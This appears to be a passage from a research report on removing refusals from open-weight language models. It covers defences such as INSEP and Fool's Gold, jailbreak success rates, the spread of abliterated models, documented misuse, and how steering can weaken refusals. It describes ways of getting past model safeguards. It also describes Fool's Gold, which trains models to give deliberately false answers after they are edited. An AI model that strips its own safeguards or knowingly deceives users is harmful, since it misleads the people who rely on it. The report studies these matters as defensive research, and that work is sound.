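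A broken model looks compliant under phrase matching and safe under a harm classifier. Llama 3.2 1B with latent adversarial training had an average harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless test requests. Gemma 2 2B with AMRA had a harm score of 0.007, and only 17% of its answers were direct.

The composite score is designed to expose this by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm, the lowest of three behaviour scores (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests), and the share of exam accuracy that the model kept. Using the lowest behaviour score means that a low refusal rate, for example, can't offset gibberish. On Qwen2.5-7B, the composite score is about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42 for AMRA and 0.92 × 0.94 × 1 = 0.86 for INSEP.

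Measuring harm alone would also have been misleading in INSEP's own training. When the researchers dropped the requirement to keep answering harmless requests, average harm fell even further, but many responses became incoherent or evasive and the composite score dropped from 0.878 to 0.486.

### Attackers outside the benchmark

The attackers in the benchmark could compute a new direction from the defended model, choose the layer to edit and, in Heretic's case, search over many settings. They mostly used harmful and harmless prompts from the same public collections as INSEP's training. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker using prompts from a different collection did no better, reaching harm of 0.033 compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

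Searching over token positions helped the attacker more. INSEP normally trains only on the activation at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could choose among the last five positions, the worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.328, well below the 0.795 without a defence. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced that to 0.133, but this took more than three times as many training steps.

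Brugere and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could use optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models. Such a search doesn't need the difference in means, which is what INSEP hides. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that match the full spread of the harmful and harmless activations, and the repeated re-estimation that defeated DDO. Nobody has built a weight edit that estimates refusal nonlinearly, but the researchers think one is likely.

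Fine-tuning is a more immediate gap. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the harm score on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without any defence. The other defences did about equally badly, and four of the seven scored worse than the undefended model. The researchers call fine-tuning a separate threat and leave it out of their ranking, but for someone who has downloaded a model, it is another way to remove refusals. INSEP therefore blocks the easiest method and leaves a harder one available, which should hinder casual users more than determined attackers.

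### Accepting removal and falsifying the answers

Fool's Gold, by Russinovich at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed. It trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to answer hazardous requests fluently but get a critical detail wrong. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong has little reason to trust any of them.

The method depends on tying a behaviour to the edited state. Russinovich first tested this with a harmless marker phrase on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When he simulated abliteration while training the model to use the phrase, it appeared in 0.55% of responses before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the rate fell from 78.31% before the edit to 0.14% afterwards.

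The full defence trains the model to give false answers under the simulated edit, while other training terms preserve its refusals and its ordinary answers. A second stage rewards further flawed answers over the usable ones the model still gives. Russinovich applied this to eight models and tested them with chemical and biological requests. Seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After a successful edit, an automated judge found a flaw that would make the procedure fail in 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in edited models without the defence.

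The defence's measured gain depends heavily on the judge. A specialist confirmed 86% of the judge's findings of fatal flaws but found flaws in many answers it had passed, including answers from undefended models. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated gain. A standard jailbreak judge would miss the defence's effect because it would rate the confident false answers as successful attacks.

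Asking repeatedly can also recover correct answers. Russinovich had a program sample 64 answers to each request and combine the most common version of every critical detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on the Qwen3 model and 15 of 24 on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Fine-tuning the Qwen3 model on hazardous answers from an unrelated model cut its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%, so the defence is weakest against attackers who already have another source of information.

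This method compromises honesty more than the others do, because the developer deliberately trains a model to deceive in some circumstances. People share edited models as downloads, so someone who is not an attacker and doesn't know a model's history could receive a confident falsehood. A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than the right one. The judge rated 6.9% of the defended models' outputs as potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3% of ordinary flawed outputs. Russinovich says a release would need a clear warning to later users, and he has not released any of the defended models.

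The training can also make models less useful. The falsehoods also appeared in answers to requests outside the training topics, mostly requests for a procedure. Most of the models gave roughly as many correct answers to benign laboratory questions as before, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers 4 to 5 points more often even without an edit. After the edit, it answered about 10 points fewer of those questions correctly.

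### Would these defences stop a read-only attack?

A read-only attack does not change the model's weights or activations, so a defence against removal may not affect it. Fool's Gold gives the clearest evidence. On the defended Qwen3 model, ordinary jailbreak prompts got past refusal in 98.3% of attempts, and the judge found fatal flaws in 18.6% of the answers, about the same as for the original model. The defence deliberately avoids adding falsehoods to the unedited model's answers, since they would also reach its ordinary users.

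For the other defences, the nearest evidence comes from prompt attacks that aren't guided by activations. Muhamed and colleagues ran several of these on Llama 3 8B. GCG uses gradients to find a nonsense string to add to the request. PAIR has a second language model reword the request until the attack succeeds. The last column gives results for jailbreaks that people wrote.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten jailbreaks |
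|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 55.1% | 2.9% |
| Representation rerouting | 3.8% | 32.1% | 8.2% |
| ReFAT | 30.6% | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| DDO | 1.7% | 37.5% | 1.2% |

DDO and representation rerouting helped a lot against nonsense strings, but PAIR still succeeded on about a third of requests with either defence. LatentBreak's prompts, like PAIR's, are readable rewordings, so PAIR may be a better guide than nonsense strings to how these defences would perform against LatentBreak, though this is conjecture. Mura and colleagues did find that LatentBreak succeeded less often on models hardened against jailbreaks than on most ordinary ones, but none of the studies here tested an attack of that kind.

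Yu and colleagues give a reason to expect some protection from training. They collected successful prompts from four attacks and found that, on average, each attack shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all of these prompts stopped working. They conclude that prompt attacks and directional ablation share a mechanism, and that training against one should therefore help against the other.

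The second result is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the refusal direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so resetting the component might block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. ReFAT's results also fit the theory poorly, although it is the defence built most directly on it. In the test by Muhamed and colleagues, ReFAT nearly halved PAIR's success rate but did not reduce GCG's.

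INSEP could affect read-only attacks differently depending on what they measure. On Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP cut the squared distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 5.06 to 0.05 at the layer the researchers examined, so closeness to the harmless average might give LatentBreak's search little guidance. A probe would still guide the search well, because the two groups remain almost perfectly separable along another direction. But if that direction tracks content and has little to do with refusal, lowering the probe's score might not make the model more likely to answer. Because the groups remain separable, a company that hosts an INSEP model should still be able to use probes to detect harmful requests.

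## Who has this access in practice, and what harm follows

Training a model to resist edits matters most when the person seeking harmful help runs the model themselves, because anyone else also has to get past the host's safeguards. The four levels of access from the start of the report correspond to a few real parties.

| Party | Reads activations | Edits activations or weights | Safeguards that remain |
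|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads an open-weight model | Yes | Both | Only those in the weights |
| Someone who steals a closed model's weights | Yes | Both | Only those in the weights |
| A company that hosts a model | Yes | Both | Whatever filters and probes it chooses to run |
| A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model | Usually not | Weights, indirectly, by supplying training examples | The host's filters and probes |
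| A customer of a host that offers steering | Usually not | Activations, within the host's limits | The host's filters and probes |
| An ordinary user of a closed model | No | Neither | The model's refusals and the host's filters and probes |

Someone who steals a model may get a more capable one than someone who downloads an open model. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its refusals, though the host can inspect their training examples and test the fine-tuned model.

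Almost all the public evidence concerns people who download models, because many of them upload the versions they have edited.

### How many edited models there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, for names, tags and descriptions with words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. They made up about 0.4% of the over two million models on Hugging Face at the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a popular ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads alone.

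These figures are only a rough guide to how many people use such models, because the same person may download a model many times. The search also used the term "roleplay", so the results could include models that still refuse harmful requests, and it would miss an edited model with a name that doesn't suggest the edit.

Many models lack safeguards for reasons other than abliteration. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and identified 11,598 that lacked safeguards as of July 2025. They could link only 548 of these to abliteration and 1,620 to training or fine-tuning. About three quarters were compressed copies of other models, probably including some abliterated ones, so 548 is likely an undercount. The total also includes base models that never learned to refuse. One of them, Mistral 7B, was the most downloaded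 model in the total, with nearly 20 million downloads.

Abliteration has since become much more common. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. By then they outnumbered models whose safeguards people had removed in other ways. NPR points to new tools that can make the edit automatically in a few minutes. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, but that count includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored", so it doesn't show that the number of abliterated models was still rising.

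All these figures count uploaded files, so they leave out run-time edits, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how many people use those.

In the 2025 search, the top five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, or roughly 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. One skilled person can therefore remove refusals for many people who wouldn't know how to do it themselves.

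### What edited models agree to do

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests, fully or in part, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the responses, and its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched the author's in 99.7% of 300 cases.

The gap is far too large to be noise, but it doesn't measure the effect of abliteration alone. Most of the 20 models derive from originals that were not among the five. Some had also been fine-tuned, or merged with other models by blending their weights. The unmodified models varied too, and one of them, a distilled DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests.

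The requests also vary widely in how harmful they are. Some reflect Chinese or EU rules, including one that asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Compliance with plainly harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%.

Lin and colleagues directly compared modified models with the models they came from. They sampled 12 models for each method of removing safeguards and gave each model 55 harmful requests. The abliterated models answered 68.0% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for their originals. The abliterated models' responses also scored 4.3 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.5 for the originals. About a third of the abliterated models' responses still contained a refusal phrase, so the models people share may be less thoroughly edited than those in the best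 laboratory results. However, some of those phrases could be disclaimers before a harmful answer.

Neither study tested whether the harmful answers were correct, or whether they would have helped anyone.

### Willingness and competence

A model that agrees to help with an attack may still be bad at it. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and competence separately in three small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their test had 30 legitimate security tasks (such as repairing vulnerable code), 20 general tasks, and 10 requests that a model should refuse. They compared the original models with versions that had a direction removed at run time and versions fine-tuned on 240 examples of security work. Scores for the security and general tasks run from 0 to 1.

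| Change to the model | Security score | Security tasks refused | General score | Unsafe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 17% | 0.74 | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 0.76 | 10% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 0.72 | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 0.83 | 13% |

Removing the refusal direction raised the number of unsafe requests the three models answered from 3 to 14 out of a combined 30, but hardly improved their security work. Fine-tuning nearly doubled their security score and left them almost as unwilling to answer unsafe requests as before. On this evidence, the models did poorly at security work mostly because they lacked skill, which removing the refusal direction can't give them.

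However, removing refusals could raise scores only slightly on this test, because the original models refused only 17% of the security tasks. If a refusal scores zero, the models averaged 0.46 / 0.83 = 0.55 on the tasks they attempted. Attempting every task at that standard would have raised the overall score by only 0.09. A model that refused most of the tasks could have gained much more.

The fine-tuned models may also have learned the style of answer that the automatic scoring rewards. A stricter check ran the repaired code for four tasks. The pass rate was 25% for the original model, 25% with the refusal direction removed, and 50% after fine-tuning. The result for four directions is odd, because removing more of the refusal signal should not make a model refuse more, but it may mean little with 10 unsafe requests per model.

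Edits can also reduce competence. In a small pilot by Isaac and Gervais, removing the refusal direction lowered the security score of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12, although Arditi and colleagues found little loss on exam questions in much larger models. Isaac and Gervais did not test weight edits, so the loss may be different in the models that people download. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsensical and another 0.6% were errors, while the unmodified models produced neither. The paper concludes that modified models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but its experiment didn't include any.

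Removing refusals can enable more harm when the model is more capable. Stokel-Walker describes tests that Anthropic ran in September 2026 on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed. These results show that a model with some real skill at attacks is available for anyone to edit, but because the tests were separate, they don't establish how well an edited GLM-5.3 writes exploits.

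An edited model can also contribute to harm by doing only part of a task. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a demonstration in which researchers used an unrestricted model to write a first version of malicious code, then used a more capable model, with its safeguards intact, to improve it. Judging the risk by the edited model's abilities alone may therefore underestimate it.

### Documented misuse

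There is much less evidence that edited models have caused harm than that they comply with harmful requests. People run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask, so most of what researchers know comes from advertisements, forum posts and the few services whose workings they can trace.

In the most systematic search, Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on models without safeguards. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, and journalists had reported that one of them hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers also found 32 listings involving models without safeguards among 16,106 they collected from three underground forums. Twenty of these promoted applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build one.

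This is good evidence that a market exists, but it can't show how much of the harm comes from abliteration. Some of the forum advertisers claimed to use GPT-J, an early base model that had no refusals to remove. Of the web applications, 71% also offered ordinary or closed models, so their customers didn't always depend on a modified one. The researchers counted services rather than victims. They also found 229 open-source applications built on models without safeguards, but only 14 had a malicious purpose.

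Individual cases are harder to interpret. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit whose findings NPR cites, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The claim doesn't establish which model it was, how someone had modified it or whether its answers were accurate. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls with AI got a recommendation for a tool that edits out refusals, but the user may not have tried it.

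*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, September 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found an unrestricted AI service that was sold by subscription and could generate malware. Such a service could run on an abliterated model, a fine-tuned model, a base model or a jailbroken closed model, so we can't count it as harm from editing without knowing which one it uses.

Some companies sell edited models openly. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Californian start-up that built its product on GLM-5.3 within weeks of that model's release. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026), in *AI安全擔憂之際*, adds that the company removed the model's refusals by editing its weights, kept blocks on text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, and offers the model for work such as security testing. Wright later reported that the company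 launched a cheaper version in October. Customers can only send the model text, but they still get the effect of the weight edit.

Tests of competence also miss the harm a model could do by encouraging violence. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries more about encouragement than about information, because some abliterated models respond to violent plans with enthusiasm. That might make an isolated person more likely to act, even if the model's technical advice was poor. This concern is based on demonstrations, and no case has been documented so far.

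### Weakening refusal by accident

A host can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Steering requires no retraining, so it is a convenient way to make a model more helpful or control the format of its answers. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how such steering affects refusal in a scenario where only the host can edit activations and an attacker can only send prompts.

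They steered three older open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, in two ways. To make the models more compliant, they paired each of 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and found a direction that separated the two. To make the models answer in JSON, a structured data format, they took the difference in mean activations between 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Both edits worked. On Gemma, for example, compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

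The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench without using a jailbreak. Compliance steering raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%. Llama 3 had refused only 2% of harmless requests before steering, so a host would have gained almost nothing from it. JSON steering raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that rewrites prompts succeeded on Llama 2 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering.

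The compliance result is not very surprising, because a direction that separates refusing from helping is a kind of refusal direction, even when it comes from harmless requests. The JSON result is more worrying because the aim of that steering has nothing to do with refusal. Xiong and colleagues found that both kinds of steering changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. A reply that opens with a JSON bracket doesn't open with the "I'm sorry" that usually begins a refusal.

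In a plot of the activations, steering also moved about 60% of the harmful requests across a line separating them from harmless ones. This is weaker evidence, because such plots can distort distances.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for the cause in the refusal direction. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, both as written and with two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. Without a template, the change was usually less than 15 points.

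The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them less successful and also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. If a host adds m times a steering vector v to an activation, the component along the refusal direction r changes by

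m(v·r)

Suppose r = (1, 0) and v = (−1, 3). Most of v lies along the second coordinate, which might represent the trait the host cares about, and the cosine between v and r is only −0.32. Adding v still lowers the refusal component by 1. If a harmful request normally has a refusal component of 2 and the model refuses above 1.5, steering lowers the component to 1 and the model answers the request.

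In five of the six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected the jailbreak template with the clearest results. The smallest model showed no such relationship. The relationship was steepest in the largest model, Qwen 2.5 32B, where a cosine 0.1 lower was associated with an extra rise of about 19 percentage points in the attack success rate for each unit of steering strength.

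Li and colleagues tested whether the overlap was the cause by removing it from each vector before adding the vector to the activations. In the example, this turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), so adding the vector no longer changes the refusal component. Steering's average effect on attacks shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest, so the overlap was probably not the whole cause. The researchers suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, such as those in the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues, or that later layers restore the removed component.

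A host therefore can't make a steering vector safe just by removing its overlap with one direction. Xiong and colleagues had some early success when they instead included harmful prompts in the data used to compute the vector. They also recommend attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. Neither team measured how many companies steer the models they host, so nobody knows how common the problem is outside the laboratory.

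### How much risk the edits add

Refusals in open-weight models are arguably a weak safeguard, partly because people can remove them cheaply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which a team used fine-tuning to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Abliteration costs even less. Stokel-Walker adds that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but mass distribution makes the edited models available to everybody else.

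A developer who accepts this argument would judge an open model's risks as if it had no refusals, and would look for other protections. One option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since removing refusals can't reveal what a model never learned. NPR mentions early research in which filtering out text about making biological weapons reduced how often a model gave harmful information.

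Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2024 that their method made little difference to the risk because fine-tuning could already remove refusals. The documented misuse is mostly erotic role-play, and the small models that Isaac and Gervais edited became more willing to comply but not much more competent. The developer of one editing tool told NPR that AI models are like search engines, which criminals also use. He also argues that unrestricted models will entrench existing power if only the powerful have them. Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and police could use one to simulate a terrorist plot.

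The two cases are partly compatible. If fine-tuning had already made refusals easy to remove, nobody should have relied on them. The main disagreement is about how dangerous the models are without refusals.

The evidence that the added risk is small is dated or comes from small models. A model with 3 billion parameters has few dangerous capabilities that removing refusals could unlock, and Lin and colleagues collected their forum listings and applications before GLM-5.3 existed. The International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people will be able to edit models roughly as capable as today's best closed ones within about a year, and the claim of small added risk will need new evidence.

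### What hosts and governments require

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether this rules out abliterated models in general is a matter of interpretation. Lin and colleagues treat uploading any model without safeguards as a violation, but Stokel-Walker notes that someone who removes safeguards has not necessarily designed the model for those purposes. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about the issue.

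Lin and colleagues write that Hugging Face intervened only when users reported such models. Only 16.5% of the models they identified carried the company's label for content unsuitable for some audiences. In early October 2026, the company took down an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Another abliterated version from the same uploader was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The company did not explain why it treated the two differently. If the marketing was the reason, an uploader could satisfy the rule by rewriting the description.

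A stricter policy could have a large effect at first because a few accounts supply most of the downloads, but the effect would probably not last. A third of the models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had already spread to other platforms, and the tool developer who spoke to NPR is working to keep his software available in case hosts remove abliterated models.

As of early September 2026, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary framework in August for leading developers to check new models for safety before release, but it did not cover open-source models. In April, House lawmakers attended a demonstration of abliterated models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, called it frightening how readily available the software was.

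China and the EU have more rules about what AI systems may do, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* bases some of its test requests on them, including requests to design a social scoring system and to manipulate children into revealing financial information. The paper also notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on a Chinese hosting platform. But such rules are much harder to enforce against somebody who downloads a model, modifies it and runs it at home than against a company that runs a service. The paper therefore suggests adapting liability law to decentralised AI and working with the small number of accounts that distribute most of the models.

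Licences give developers some legal control over what others do with their models, but many users ignore the terms. Lin and colleagues found 98 models without safeguards behind web applications. Of these models, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use, but 25 of the 52 applications were using models with that restriction commercially.
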